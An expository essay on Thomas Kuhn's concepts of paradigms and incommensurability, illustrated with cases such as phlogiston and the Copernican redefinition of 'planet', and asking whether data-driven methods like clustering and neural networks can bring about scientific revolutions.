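# Kuhn's incommensurability thesis and whether data-driven methods can produce scientific revolutions

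## Kuhn's account of how a science changes

Thomas Kuhn (1922–1996) was an American physicist who turned to the history of science and then to its philosophy. His best-known thesis is that a science occasionally replaces the framework its members work within, and that the old and new frameworks are incommensurable, meaning they share no common measure of concepts, problems or standards. Much scientific work now relies on methods that search large bodies of data for patterns, from fitting a curve to training a neural network. Scientists gather those data using the instruments and categories of some framework. Kuhn's thesis therefore raises the question of whether these methods can help overturn a framework or can only fill in the one scientists used to gather the data.

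The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn* traces his ideas to his reading of Aristotle, who at first struck him as an inexplicably poor scientist. When Kuhn stopped reading the texts through later physics, he suddenly found that he could follow them and that Aristotle was an excellent scientist. This was hard to reconcile with the usual picture of science as a growing stock of truths, to which each generation adds while removing a few errors. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, Kuhn (1962) proposed instead that long periods of settled work alternate with episodes in which a research community discards part of what it thought it knew.

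### Paradigms

Kuhn called what holds a settled science together a "paradigm". He first used the word for a scientific achievement, such as Newton's *Principia*, that was impressive enough to draw a lasting group of researchers away from rival approaches and open-ended enough to leave them many problems to solve. He then used it in many other ways, and Margaret Masterman, a sympathetic reader, counted at least twenty-two uses in all.

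In a 1969 Postscript, Kuhn reduced these to two. In the wide sense, a paradigm is everything the members of a research community share that explains why they understand one another and mostly agree. Kuhn now called this a "disciplinary matrix". It includes formulas that nobody in the group disputes, models (gas molecules behave like tiny billiard balls), values such as accuracy and simplicity, and exemplars. An exemplar, which is a paradigm in the narrow sense, is a solved problem that students work through and later imitate, often of the kind found at the end of a textbook chapter.

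He thought the narrow sense the deeper one, and Newton's second law shows why. A student who has memorised that force equals mass times acceleration, f = ma, cannot yet do much with it. For a body in free fall the law becomes

mg = m(d²s/dt²),

where s is the distance fallen, t the time and g the acceleration due to gravity. For a simple pendulum of length l, at an angle θ from the vertical, it becomes

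mg sin θ = −ml(d²θ/dt²),

and for two coupled oscillators it turns into a pair of equations. On Kuhn's account the student learns to write the right version by coming to see a new problem as like one already solved. If someone asks "like it in what respect?", the student has no complete answer, and Kuhn advised against looking for one. Research goes forward in the same way. Huygens treated a solid pendulum as a collection of the point-like pendulums that Galileo had studied, and Daniel Bernoulli then found the speed of water leaving a tank by treating the water as Huygens had treated the pendulum.

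Critics took this for an appeal to private intuition. Kuhn replied that the skill belongs to the group, which tests it and passes it on, and that it can be analysed. He was himself experimenting with a computer program to analyse it. Many machines now learn from examples without stated rules, which is close to Kuhn's own picture of how scientists learn. This resemblance counts both for and against the idea that machines could produce a revolution, since the student learns the community's existing way of grouping things from the examples.

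### Normal science and its interruption

Normal science is research that solves problems within an accepted paradigm without questioning it. Kuhn compares it to puzzle-solving because the researcher has good reason to think a solution exists, and if she fails to find it, her colleagues will blame her and not the theory.

Much of normal science is measurement, but Kuhn denied that scientists find laws by taking measurements for their own sake and then looking for a pattern. One of his examples is Coulomb's law of electrical attraction. Earlier investigators had measured electrical forces with ordinary pan balances and found no simple regularity. Coulomb built an apparatus to measure the force between point charges because he already believed that every particle of electric fluid acts on every other at a distance, and that only this force was likely to depend on distance in a simple way. A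 few cases from early physics are thin support for such a general claim, but this is a good one because investigators already had data from the pan balances and could not find a law in them.

The chemistry of burning illustrates the rest of Kuhn's account. Most eighteenth-century chemists explained combustion by saying that combustible materials contain a substance called phlogiston and release it as they burn. The theory explained many facts. For example, it held that metals resemble one another much more than their ores do because all metals contain phlogiston.

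But many metals gain weight when roasted, although they should be losing something. This is an anomaly, a result that the accepted paradigm should explain and does not. Chemists had long known of it without much concern, because not everyone took weight as the measure of how much matter a body contains, and wood gets lighter when it burns. According to Kuhn, the anomaly grew worse because chemists came to use the balance routinely and learned to trap the gases that reactions give off. The spread of Newton's theory of gravity also persuaded them that more weight must mean more matter. Some now proposed that phlogiston had negative weight, others that particles of fire entered the metal as phlogiston left. By the early 1770s there were almost as many versions of the theory as there were chemists working on gases. Kuhn calls such a condition a crisis. Researchers lose confidence that the paradigm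 can solve its own puzzles and no longer quite agree on what the paradigm is.

In 1774 Joseph Priestley heated red oxide of mercury and collected the gas that came off. He took it for nitrous oxide, and a year later for common air with less phlogiston than usual. Antoine Lavoisier, perhaps after a hint from Priestley, also identified it at first as air, though purer. By 1777 Lavoisier was announcing a theory that burning bodies take something from the air. He had also concluded that the gas was distinct and one of the two main constituents of the atmosphere, which Priestley never accepted.

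Most chemists did, and the change was a scientific revolution in Kuhn's sense, meaning that an incompatible paradigm replaced all or part of an older one. Chemistry also lost the phlogiston theory's explanation of why metals are alike. Kuhn points out that for much of the nineteenth century, chemists did not count a theory's failure to explain the qualities of substances against it.

### Why a surprising result is not yet a revolution

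Priestley collected oxygen before Lavoisier understood it, so Kuhn thinks the question "who discovered oxygen, and when?" has no clear answer. To discover a new kind of thing, a scientist must recognise both that something is there and what it is, and recognising what it is may require concepts that nobody has yet.

Even the first part can fail. Both men ran the standard test for the "goodness" of air, which was to mix two volumes of the gas with one of nitric oxide, shake the mixture over water and measure what remained. Common air and the new gas both left about one volume, so both men classed the new gas as air. Much later, and partly by accident, Priestley tried four times as much nitric oxide, and almost nothing remained. Long experience with ordinary air had shaped the procedure, and its standard proportions did not distinguish the new gas from ordinary air.

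Most known anomalies do not lead to major change. For sixty years after Newton's first computation, his theory predicted only half the observed motion of the moon's perigee, the point of its orbit nearest the earth. A few people proposed changing the law of gravity, but in 1750 Alexis Clairaut showed that the error was in the mathematics used to apply it. Astronomers also knew that Mercury's orbit did not quite match Newton's theory, and hardly anyone doubted the theory because of it. Explaining Mercury's orbit did turn out to require a new theory, Einstein's general relativity, but by Kuhn's account the discrepancy had played no part in the crisis that led to that theory. An astronomer could not have known from the two discrepancies alone which one required a better calculation and which required new physics.

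Kuhn argues that no theory ever fits everything, so either nothing counts as a counterexample or every theory faces counterexamples all the time. Scientists who dropped a theory at the first misfit would have none left. On his reading of the historical record, they keep a paradigm until another is available, then compare both with nature and with each other. He had no full answer to why some anomalies are pressing and others can wait. Sometimes a pressing anomaly contradicts a basic principle, and sometimes it obstructs something people badly want, as errors in astronomy obstructed calendar reform in Copernicus's day. A crisis can also end without a revolution, because the old methods may solve the problem or the community may shelve it for a later generation.

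### What Kuhn later changed

Kuhn later qualified several parts of this account. In the Postscript he said that a crisis usually precedes a revolution, but he no longer treated it as a strict requirement. He added that a crisis can start outside the field it affects, for example when a new instrument such as the electron microscope arrives from elsewhere. He also stressed that revolutions can be small. One might involve fewer than twenty-five people and look like ordinary progress to everyone else. Forrester recalls in *On Kuhn's Case* that Kuhn also came to regard it as a "significant mistake" to have distinguished scientific communities by their subject matter, because a paradigm belongs primarily to a group of people.

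Kuhn's distinction between normal and revolutionary phases remained in dispute. The philosopher Stephen Toulmin objected that scientists revise their ideas far more often, and less dramatically, than the two phases suggest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds the example of the discovery of DNA's double helix structure, which came out of normal research and resolved no crisis, yet immediately suggested how cells copy genetic information and transformed biology. One can fairly reply that the discovery replaced no paradigm and so was not a revolution in Kuhn's sense. But then a data-driven method might also transform a field without producing a Kuhnian revolution, and the transformation alone is no evidence that such a revolution has occurred.

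Kindi argues in *The Kuhnian Strawman* that historical counterexamples like these do not refute Kuhn's model. Kuhn later said that he and his allies had overemphasised the empirical side of their work, and that they could have derived the model from first principles by viewing science as something that develops over time. If he was right, historical cases are weaker evidence about the model, whether they seem to support it or, like a revolution without a crisis, to contradict it.

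Kuhn's comparison with religious conversion caused the most trouble. In 1962 he had written that a change of paradigm is a conversion that nobody can force, and had likened it to a gestalt switch, as when a drawing of a duck suddenly looks like a rabbit. Critics concluded that he thought theory change was irrational. In the Postscript, Kuhn separated persuasion from conversion. Scientists on opposite sides can treat each other as speakers of different languages, learn to translate, and persuade each other with good reasons, which eventually decide the matter for the group. He kept "conversion" only for a last step, in which a scientist stops translating and finds that she is thinking in the new language. Some never take that step, even after the arguments have convinced them. Kuhn also revised his account of incommensurability almost entirely. Sankey (1993), in *Kuhn's Changing Concept of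 Incommensurability*, judged that by then it had little in common with the original.

### Data-driven methods

A data-driven method searches a large body of data for patterns, with few hypotheses about the subject fixed in advance. Enthusiasts have called such research a "fourth paradigm", meaning a way of working rather than a paradigm in either of Kuhn's senses. The method starts from a dataset, a collection of cases that somebody has described in the same terms, called variables. Suppose one of Priestley's contemporaries had drawn up a dataset of gases. Each row would be a sample, and the columns might record its colour, whether it dissolves readily in water, and how much gas remains after the standard nitric oxide test. Some datasets also contain labels, the answers that the method has to learn to give. Here the label would be the chemist's name for the gas.

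Training means adjusting the numbers inside the method, its parameters, until its answers come close to the recorded ones. How close they are is measured by a loss function, a score that training tries to improve, usually by making it smaller. A common choice is the mean squared error,

L = (1/n) Σ (yᵢ − ŷᵢ)²,

where n is the number of cases, yᵢ the recorded value for case i, and ŷᵢ the method's answer.

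Four kinds of method recur in the debate:

- Curve fitting takes a type of formula, such as a straight line, and finds the parameters that bring it closest to the measured points.
- Clustering uses no labels and sorts cases into groups whose members resemble one another on the recorded variables.
- A neural network passes its input through layers of simple connected units, and by adjusting the strengths of the connections it can approximate relations for which nobody has written a formula.
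- A language model is a neural network trained on a vast quantity of text to predict what comes next, usually with further training to answer questions and carry out tasks.

None of them works from the data alone. Kuhn remarks that philosophers have repeatedly shown that more than one theory will fit any given collection of data. Infinitely many curves pass through ten points, so something in the method must determine which one it returns. Whatever leads a learning method to some generalisations rather than others that fit the same data is called its inductive bias.

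In the imaginary table of gases, the old framework can enter through the labels or the choice of columns. A network trained on Priestley's labels would achieve a low loss by classifying his new gas as "dephlogisticated air". Clustering ignores the labels, but on those three columns it would group the gas with common air, because both are colourless, neither dissolves readily, and both leave about the same residue. A column for the test with four times the nitric oxide would separate them, but somebody has to think of adding it. The chemist would then have an unexplained group of samples, far from a theory of combustion.

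### Three questions about data and revolutions

Data might contribute at three points in the process Kuhn describes, so it helps to divide the main question. Can data analysis expose the failure of a framework? Can it supply the concepts of a new one? Can it settle the choice between the two?

The answers can differ even for a single case. Observations of Mercury revealed a discrepancy with Newton's theory long before anyone could explain it, but they did not cause a crisis or supply any of the concepts of general relativity. Once Einstein had the theory, its precise agreement with those observations counted heavily in its favour.

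Kuhn's account gives some ground for optimism on the first question. An anomaly is a departure from what the paradigm led people to expect, and the more exact the expectation, the easier the departure is to detect. Statistical methods are good at detecting such departures. Deciding whether a departure is one more puzzle or a sign that the framework has failed takes further judgement, and the cases of the moon and Mercury suggest that the data may be of little help with it.

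The second question looks harder. Besides adding a gas to the list of known substances, Lavoisier's chemistry reclassified metals from compounds to elements, which changed what chemists meant by "compound" and "element." A method that takes its variables and labels from the old chemistry would have to reach such a reclassification while working within them.

Kuhn wrote in the Postscript that there is "no neutral algorithm for theory-choice". Scientists on both sides may value accuracy, simplicity and fruitfulness but weigh them differently, without either side making a mistake. Training a model on a loss function is an algorithm that will rank any two theories that yield predictions for the same dataset, but somebody must first choose what the dataset contains. In the 1780s, a dataset of the weights of roasted metals would have favoured Lavoisier's theory, while one of the properties that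 metals share would have favoured phlogiston.

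## What incommensurability means

Kuhn borrowed the word from geometry. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Incommensurability of Scientific Theories* traces the idea to Euclid's *Elements*. Two lengths are incommensurable if no unit, however small, fits a whole number of times into both. The side and the diagonal of a square are such a pair. Suppose a unit did fit n times into the side and m times into the diagonal, and take the largest unit that does, so that m and n have no common factor. By Pythagoras's theorem,

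m² = 2n².

Then m² is even, so m is even and equals 2k for some whole number k. Substituting gives n² = 2k², so n is also even. But then m and n share the factor 2, which contradicts the choice of unit, so no common unit exists.

No unit measures both the side and the diagonal of a square exactly, but people can still compare the two lengths. The diagonal is between 1.414 and 1.415 times as long as the side, and further calculation can narrow that range as far as anyone likes. Kuhn pointed this out in 1976, in a passage that Sankey quotes, because many readers thought he had said that rival theories could not be compared.

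Before Kuhn, the bacteriologist Ludwik Fleck had described an old concept of disease and the newer one that imperfectly replaced it as incommensurable. Kuhn acknowledged a major debt to Fleck's 1935 book. Fleck thought such changes of meaning happen all the time, while Kuhn connected them with revolutions.

### The three strands of 1962

In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, Kuhn used "incommensurability" for changes in problems and standards, concepts, and perception, which he treated as parts of a single change.

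Kuhn's main example of changed standards is the reception of Newton's theory of gravity. In the seventeenth century, natural philosophers had come to think that a proper explanation refers only to the size, shape, position and motion of particles of matter. Saying that a stone falls because its "nature" drives it down now sounded like wordplay, and Molière mocked a doctor who said that opium causes sleep because it has the power to do so. An innate attraction between all particles seemed no better an explanation than the stone's nature, so many people rejected Newton's theory. Others, including Newton, looked for a mechanism behind the attraction but found none. Scientists could not do without the *Principia*, so they gradually gave up the standard. By the middle of the eighteenth century, almost all of them took attraction to be a basic property of matter, like shape.

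The new standard affected other sciences. By the 1740s, students of electricity could speak of an attractive "virtue" in the electric fluid without inviting ridicule. They also came to recognise charging by induction, in which a charged body affects another without touching it. Earlier workers who noticed the effect had often attributed it to leaks in the apparatus.

Physicists stopped asking what causes gravity, and the question returned only when general relativity offered an answer. In a revolution, scientists can drop problems they used to think important, and even solutions they already had, as when chemists gave up the phlogiston theory's explanation of why metals are alike. Philosophers call this "Kuhn loss". Both of these losses proved temporary, but while such losses last, nobody can rank two paradigms simply by counting the problems each has solved, because their supporters disagree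 about which problems to count.

Concepts also change, often while the words for them stay the same. Kuhn at first had trouble with Aristotle partly because he took "motion" to mean change of place. The Greek word, *kinesis*, also covers growing and shrinking, changes of quality, and coming into being and passing away, so a stone's fall is only one kind of *kinesis*. Kuhn makes a similar point about people who scoffed at Einstein because, they thought, space cannot be curved. He argues that they were not simply mistaken, since what everyone had previously meant by "space" was flat, and Newtonian physics would not have worked otherwise. Likewise, being stationary was part of what Copernicus's critics meant by "earth".

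Kuhn thought changed perception was the most fundamental of the three, and he had the most trouble explaining it. One of his examples, in the chapter of the 1962 book called *Revolutions as Changes of World View*, is the discovery of Uranus. On at least seventeen occasions between 1690 and 1781, astronomers saw a star where Uranus must have been. One of the best of them saw it on four successive nights in 1769 without noticing that it moved. In 1781 William Herschel, using a better telescope that he had built, saw a disc, whereas a star would have looked like a point. He found that the object moved and announced that it was a comet. Anders Lexell suggested that it was a planet only after months of failed attempts to fit a comet's orbit to its motion.

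Another of his examples is a weight swinging on a chain. An Aristotelian saw a heavy body falling with difficulty towards its resting place, while Galileo saw a pendulum, a body that comes close to repeating the same motion for ever. Kuhn thinks the older description was just as accurate as Galileo's. Galileo reported more regularity than there is, claiming that the time of a swing stays the same even for swings as wide as 90°.

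Kuhn wrote that the supporters of competing paradigms "practice their trades in different worlds", but also that what they look at has not changed. He admitted that he could not explain the phrase about different worlds any further. He knew that experiments on perception could only suggest an answer. Someone looking at a duck-rabbit drawing can switch between the two animals and learn to see just the lines, but a scientist has nothing beyond her eyes and instruments to check what she sees against. Sankey finds the tension between Kuhn's two claims unresolved in the 1962 book. Sometimes Kuhn means only that training shapes perception, and sometimes he seems ready to do without any world beyond what scientists perceive. The first reading is enough to explain why astronomers who expected stars recorded Uranus as a star.

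### Incompatible, incomparable, unintelligible

Kuhn described the science that follows a revolution as "not only incompatible but often actually incommensurable" with what came before. Two theories are incompatible if they cannot both be true. For example, if one astronomer says the sun is 150 million kilometres away and another says 120 million, their claims are incompatible, but they share the same concepts and a measurement can settle the disagreement. Incommensurable theories also compete, but at some points neither simply denies what the other asserts, because their key words differ in meaning.

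Scientists can still compare incommensurable theories. Ptolemy's theory and Copernicus's both predict where Mars will appear on a given night, and an astronomer can check both predictions against the sky. Kuhn denied only that anyone can fully state two such theories in a common language and compare them point by point. Sankey explains how comparison remains possible by distinguishing meaning from reference. Two statements may differ in meaning but refer to the same object, so one can ask which describes it correctly.

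People can learn to understand a theory that is incommensurable with their own. Kuhn's own evidence for incommensurability came from learning to understand Aristotle's physics.

Commentators now separate two theses that Kuhn's 1962 book did not clearly distinguish. Two theories are taxonomically incommensurable when their concepts sort the same things into kinds that cut across each other, so that some statements of one theory cannot be made in the other. They are methodologically incommensurable when no shared rule determines which theory is better. Either kind could in principle occur without the other. For example, scientists who agree on every concept may still disagree about how much simplicity matters.

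### Feyerabend's narrower version

The philosopher Paul Feyerabend introduced the term in the same year as Kuhn, in his essay "Explanation, Reduction and Empiricism". His version concerned only concepts. He held that a scientific term gets its meaning from the principles of its theory, so when two theories rest on conflicting principles, their terms differ in meaning, even in plain reports of observation. In one of his examples, "The ball fell down" can mean that the ball's impetus pushed it towards its natural place, or that gravity pulled it towards the centre of the earth.

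Feyerabend concluded that such theories are deductively disjoint, and this is all he meant by incommensurability. Neither theory implies the other, and a prediction from one can neither agree with nor contradict a prediction from the other.

Feyerabend was attacking some widely held rules of method. Ernest Nagel's account of scientific progress implied that scientists should be able to deduce the old theory from the new one as a special case, as Newton's laws seem to follow from Einstein's at low speeds. Karl Popper wanted a new theory to make a prediction that contradicts one of the old theory's. If Feyerabend was right, no theory that changes the basic concepts can meet either demand, and scientists who insisted on them would block the largest advances.

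Feyerabend argued that deductively disjoint theories can still be tested against each other. His example was Brownian motion, the irregular jitter of tiny grains suspended in a liquid. Scientists had long known of it but had no way of seeing it as a refutation of classical thermodynamics, which describes heat and energy without mentioning molecules. Einstein assumed that molecules were knocking the grains about and predicted statistically how the grains should move. Jean Perrin confirmed the prediction, and the jitter became evidence against classical thermodynamics. Feyerabend held that nobody could have discovered this conflict using the old theory alone.

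If he was right, a large body of observations may contain a refutation that no analysis in the old terms can reveal. One example cannot establish that finding the refutation in those terms was impossible, but it does show that a phenomenon can be familiar for decades before scientists treat it as evidence against a theory.

Kuhn and Feyerabend differed over how far a change of meaning spreads. Feyerabend thought it affects everything that can be derived from the theories, while Kuhn thought it affects only a few connected concepts. They also disagreed about which theories can be incommensurable. Feyerabend restricted the term to universal theories that scientists can test only indirectly. An astronomer can test Kepler's first law by watching the planets one at a time, but to test Newton's theory of gravity she must first derive more specific laws from it. Feyerabend did not consider planetary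 theory universal enough, so he denied that Ptolemy's astronomy and Copernicus's were incommensurable, whereas Kuhn considered them a model case.

After 1962, Kuhn narrowed incommensurability to concepts, while Feyerabend broadened it to include perception and which problems a science regards as legitimate. Neither thought that successive theories come closer to the truth. Kuhn's version is easier to apply to questions about data because it leaves many observations that supporters of rival theories can describe in the same way.

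### From meanings to kinds

In the 1970s Kuhn drew on the philosopher W. V. Quine to try to explain incommensurability as a failure of translation. In Quine's best-known example, a linguist hears people say "gavagai" whenever a rabbit appears. She cannot tell from their behaviour whether the word refers to rabbits, to stages in a rabbit's life or to attached rabbit parts. Quine concluded that there is no fact about which translation is correct. Sankey points out that this conclusion fits poorly with Kuhn's view that translations between theories always compromise, since a translation can fall short only if there is a fact about what the original means.

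Sankey also objects that a change of meaning does not by itself prevent translation. Two words might swap meanings, and a translator can often use a phrase where a single word is missing. Translation fails only if one theory contains terms that cannot be defined in the vocabulary of the other.

Kuhn supplied such a condition in 1983. He now said that most terms mean the same in both theories, and that problems of translation arise only for a small group of terms defined through one another. "Phlogiston", "principle" and "element" formed one such group in eighteenth-century chemistry. A modern chemist can describe many of the situations in which people used "phlogiston", but the descriptions contain "principle" and "element" in their old senses, so she has to learn the whole group together.

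Kuhn said he had meant this local version from the start. Sankey replies that nobody could have gathered that from the 1962 book, while McDowell, in *Thomas Kuhn and the Causal Theory of Reference*, argues that the book's examples make no sense on any other reading. The text gives each some support. Kuhn wrote in 1962 that after a revolution a scientist's world will seem incommensurable with the old one "here and there", which sounds local. But he also wrote that in the move to Einstein's universe the whole web of concepts had to be laid down again "on nature whole". McDowell seems right about Kuhn's intentions, though it is easy to see why so many readers missed them.

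From the late 1980s Kuhn concentrated on kind terms, the words that sort things into kinds. *The Road Since Structure* (Kuhn 1990), an address to the Philosophy of Science Association, says that in English these are roughly the nouns that can take "a" or "an", alone or within a phrase. People learn many of them in contrast with one another, so a child learning "liquid" must also learn "solid" and "gas". They learn other terms together with laws of nature. Students learn "force", "mass" and "weight" together by applying Newton's laws and Hooke's law of springs.

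Kind terms also carry expectations about how things behave. Kuhn called these expectations "normic" if they allow exceptions and "nomic" if they do not. Mayoral (2024), in *Thomas S. Kuhn*, notes that the two types play different roles in learning, which helps to separate natural kinds from artefacts.

Kuhn added a restriction, the no-overlap principle. Two kinds in one vocabulary may share members only if one kind contains the other. All dogs are mammals, so "dog" and "mammal" may share members, but no dog is also a cat and no gold ring is also a silver ring. In symbols, for any two kinds A and B, one of these must hold:

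A ∩ B = ∅, or A ⊆ B, or B ⊆ A.

When people come across something that belongs to two separate kinds, they have to redesign part of the classification, because adding another word is not enough. Kuhn's example is the duck-billed platypus, which has fur and feeds its young with milk but has a beak and lays eggs. Mladenovic (2022), in her *Editor's Introduction* to Kuhn's last writings, recalls that eighteenth-century naturalists wondered whether the animal was a mammal, a bird, a reptile or a hoax.

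### Bilinguals and new specialties

Kuhn thought that if two vocabularies sort the same things into kinds that only partly overlap, a person can learn both but cannot translate everything from one to the other. He took an example from the linguist John Lyons. In any particular case where "the cat sat on the mat" is true, a French speaker can describe the situation, using *tapis*, *paillasson* or *carpette* depending on the sort of mat. But no single French sentence is true in exactly the cases where the English one is.

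Kuhn concluded that people who cross between such vocabularies become "bilinguals, not translators". They must keep track of which community they are talking to, because the same words can make different statements in each, and in one of them may not make a statement that could be true or false. In Aristotle's vocabulary, for example, the absence of a void was a matter of definition, so a modern physicist who says Aristotle was wrong about the vacuum is addressing a different question from his.

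Gino Elia, who reviewed Kuhn's last writings for *Physics World*, complains that this doesn't explain how to carry a concept from one theory to another without losing its meaning. Aristotle's void, for example, is not a modern vacuum, but it surely corresponds to something in modern science. Kuhn would have denied that there is a general way to carry concepts over. He could still allow partial correspondences, as with the mats, but he left no method for working out how close they are.

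In the 1990 address Kuhn also redefined a revolution, from a change that requires scientists to give up part of what they believed to one that requires a local change in the classification. He observed that there are usually more specialties after a revolution than before it. A new field may split off from an older one, or form between two, as physical chemistry and molecular biology did. Each field develops its own vocabulary, journals and societies.

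Kuhn compared the division of science into specialties to the formation of biological species. Two populations become separate species when they can no longer interbreed. Differences in vocabulary similarly keep specialties apart, which lets each develop finer tools for its own problems. Incommensurability could now hold between neighbouring sciences of the same period as well as between old and new theories.

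Kuhn was developing these ideas in a book, *The Plurality of Worlds*, which he left unfinished at his death in 1996. Mladenovic published the surviving chapters in 2022. Kuhn had planned nine chapters, completed drafts of five and left a sixth incomplete. The early chapters present historical studies of Aristotle, Volta and Planck. The next ones draw on psychological research into how infants and children learn to sort things. Kuhn uses this research to support his view that people recognise members of a kind by learned similarities and differences, and don't need a list of features that all members share. The last part was to explain meaning, truth and progress, but he left only notes for it.

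Kuhn's late writings also make his talk of "different worlds" less mysterious. In a 1987 lecture, he said that a vocabulary commits its users to a set of possible worlds, all containing the same kinds of thing. Scientists try to discover which of those worlds is the actual one. Mladenovic takes this as a description of normal science, and holds that revolutions open up sets of possibilities that earlier scientists could not have described. On this picture, observations recorded in a given vocabulary can rule out most of the worlds it allows, but they can also reveal something that fits none of them, such as a platypus.

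On Mladenovic's reading, the late Kuhn held that scientists who live through a revolution can always understand their opponents, because they trained in the same way and share most of their beliefs. A revolution then seems abrupt only to a historian looking back from a distance. This reading is hard to reconcile with Kuhn's 1990 address, where he still treats breakdowns in communication as a significant feature of crises. Mladenovic also argues that communities with incommensurable vocabularies and standards can understand each other's projects but cannot work on them together.

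### "Planet" before and after Copernicus

Kuhn's favourite illustration of crossing kinds is the planet. To the Greeks, a planet was a body that wanders against the background of the fixed stars. Lalumia, in *Saving the Phenomena and Scientific Change*, lists the visible planets, in the modern sense, that they knew as Mercury, Venus, Mars, Jupiter and Saturn. Ptolemy's kind also included the sun and the moon, but not the earth, which he took to be the fixed centre around which the others moved.

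| Body | Ptolemy | Copernicus |
|---|---|---|
| Mercury, Venus, Mars, Jupiter, Saturn | planet | planet |
| Sun | planet | star |
| Moon | planet | satellite |
| Earth | fixed centre | planet |

Ptolemy's planets and Copernicus's planets have five members in common, but only Ptolemy's include the sun and the moon, and only Copernicus's include the earth. Neither kind contains the other, so the no-overlap principle forbids having both in one vocabulary. This argument needs only that the sun stopped being a planet, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also places the Copernican sun among the stars. The Copernican kind "star" partly overlaps Ptolemy's planets too, because the sun belongs to both, while Mars is not a star and Sirius is not a Ptolemaic planet.

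Suppose a follower of Ptolemy wants to add the sentence "planets orbit the sun" to her astronomy. If "planet" keeps its old meaning, the sentence implies that the sun orbits itself, and it leaves out the earth. The sentence is then false, and it also isn't what Copernicus claimed.

She might keep "planet" and introduce a new word, say "heliad", for the six bodies on Copernicus's list. Mars is then both a planet, which should circle the earth, and a heliad, which should circle the sun. Kuhn's reason for the principle, in a passage that McDowell quotes, is that anything in the overlap would fall under two incompatible laws. The earth is a further problem because it must now move, although being at rest is part of what she means by "earth". She can remove these conflicts only by giving up the old kinds, which means replacing her vocabulary rather than adding to it.

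Naming the bodies individually might seem to avoid the difficulty. "Mercury, Venus, Earth, Mars, Jupiter and Saturn go round the sun" contains no kind term for planets, and both sides can point to the bodies it names. Kuhn accepted this much in a note in *The Plurality of Worlds*, quoted by McDowell, where he says that one can trace the individual bodies through the Copernican revolution, but not the kind "planet". A follower of Ptolemy can therefore understand and test the sentence once she stops treating the earth as fixed by definition.

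But the list gives her no reason to expect anything of a seventh body, as a law would. When Lexell proposed that Herschel's object was a planet, astronomers knew at once what sort of orbit to look for. Her old vocabulary can state the facts about six named bodies but not the generalisation that covers them and the next one. This is a real failure of translation, though a much smaller one than the phrase "different worlds" suggests.

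### A test for conceptual change

The planet example suggests a way to tell a conceptual change, which alters the kinds a science uses, from a new fact stated in the old terms. It takes three steps:

1. List the members of each new or altered kind, and of the old kinds nearest to it, using individual things that both sides can identify.
2. See whether any new kind crosses an old one, so that they share some members and neither contains the other. If none does, the old vocabulary can take in the result as an addition.
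3. If two kinds do cross, ask whether they carry conflicting expectations about the members they share. If they do, one must replace the other, and the vocabularies are incommensurable at that point. If they do not, scientists have re-sorted things in a way that people can still describe in the old terms.

Aristotle's "motion" shows why the first step has to include neighbouring kinds. Modern motion, change of place, falls wholly inside Aristotle's wider kind, so if we compared only the two words, the modern kind would count as an addition. But Newton also grouped rest with steady motion in a straight line, as the states of a body on which no net force acts. That grouping only partly overlaps Aristotle's kind, because it includes steady motion and rest but not growth. Aristotle's and Newton's expectations also conflict, because Aristotle thought a moving body needed something to keep it moving,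 and Newton did not.

The test works less well for quantities, since nobody can list the members of "mass". Kuhn called terms such as "mass" and "force" singletons because they have no contrasting kinds and no place in a hierarchy. Mladenovic reports that Kuhn's notes show doubts about whether the no-overlap principle applies to all singletons, although he thought they were the main site of incommensurability in mature science. For these terms, one has to go straight to the third step and compare the laws through which students learn them.

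The discovery of Neptune gave astronomers one more planet but clearly left their kinds unchanged. By the 1840s Uranus had strayed from the path that astronomers computed for it. Urbain Le Verrier worked out where an unseen planet would have to be to cause the discrepancy, and in 1846 Johann Galle found it close to that position. Galileo had recorded Neptune as a star in 1612, so it did move from one kind to another in the records. But by the standards of 1846 he had misidentified it, and astronomers could correct the entry without redefining "star" or "planet."

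The same reasoning makes Uranus an addition, although in 1962 Kuhn called its discovery a minor paradigm change. He suggested that this change had prepared astronomers to find the asteroids after 1801, but admitted that the evidence was equivocal. Astronomers became readier to see new planets, which mattered for their work but did not change the kinds into which they sorted celestial objects. A computer that found Neptune from the same discrepancies would also have made an important discovery that the old vocabulary could describe.

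Pluto is a harder case. Astronomers counted it as the ninth planet after its discovery in 1930. In 2005 they announced another body beyond Neptune of about the same size, later named Eris, and had to decide whether it was a planet too. The International Astronomical Union ruled in 2006 that a planet of our solar system must orbit the sun, be massive enough for gravity to make it nearly round, and have cleared the neighbourhood of its orbit. Pluto doesn't meet the last condition, so the union placed it in a new kind, "dwarf planet", with Eris and Ceres, which had been classed as the largest asteroid.

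The new kind "planet" doesn't cross the old one, because all eight new planets were among the old nine. But "dwarf planet" does cross the old kinds, because it includes Pluto, an old planet, and Ceres, an old asteroid, without including all the old planets or all the old asteroids. The third step therefore decides the case. Astronomers expected Pluto to move the same way after the vote as before, because the same law of gravity applied to it under either name. Someone using the vocabulary of 2005 could also define a dwarf planet as a round body that orbits the sun among others it has not cleared away. So astronomers changed their kinds without making the old and new vocabularies incommensurable, and someone who still calls Pluto a planet can understand everything her colleagues publish about it.

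## Objections to incommensurability and the replies

Kuhn's later account depends on the claim that a person can understand some statements in one vocabulary but cannot make them in another. Several philosophers of language doubted that this claim is coherent.

### Languages that nobody could translate

The philosopher Davidson (1974), in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, took "incommensurable" to mean "not intertranslatable". He argued that nobody could have good reason to call a language untranslatable:

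1. Two people have different conceptual schemes only if their languages cannot be translated into each other.
2. To recognise sounds as speech, a listener must credit the speaker with detailed beliefs and intentions.
3. The listener cannot do that without translating the sounds.
4. So any evidence that the sounds resist translation is equally evidence that they are not speech.

Davidson considered whether a language might have some other distinguishing mark, such as fitting experience. But he thought that for a theory to fit all possible evidence is simply for it to be true, and that people grasp truth through sentences like this one:

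"Snow is white" is true if and only if snow is white.

If the quoted sentence is foreign, the second half must translate it, so Davidson saw no way to make sense of a language that is "largely true but not translatable".

The third premise is the weak one. Kuhn (1983), in *Commensurability, Comparability, Communicability*, replied that interpreting a text, which may mean learning a new language, is different from translating it. Sankey (1990), in *In defence of untranslatability*, adds that a child learning her first language has no other language to translate it into. People can also recognise a language without understanding it. Scholars generally accept, for example, that the Linear A tablets of Bronze Age Crete record a language, though nobody can read them.

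Sankey also answers the point about truth by imagining a linguist who has mastered an untranslatable language. The linguist notices that speakers can attach a certain word to the name of any sentence, and that they assert the resulting sentence exactly when they would assert the original. The linguist could reasonably conclude that this is their word for "true".

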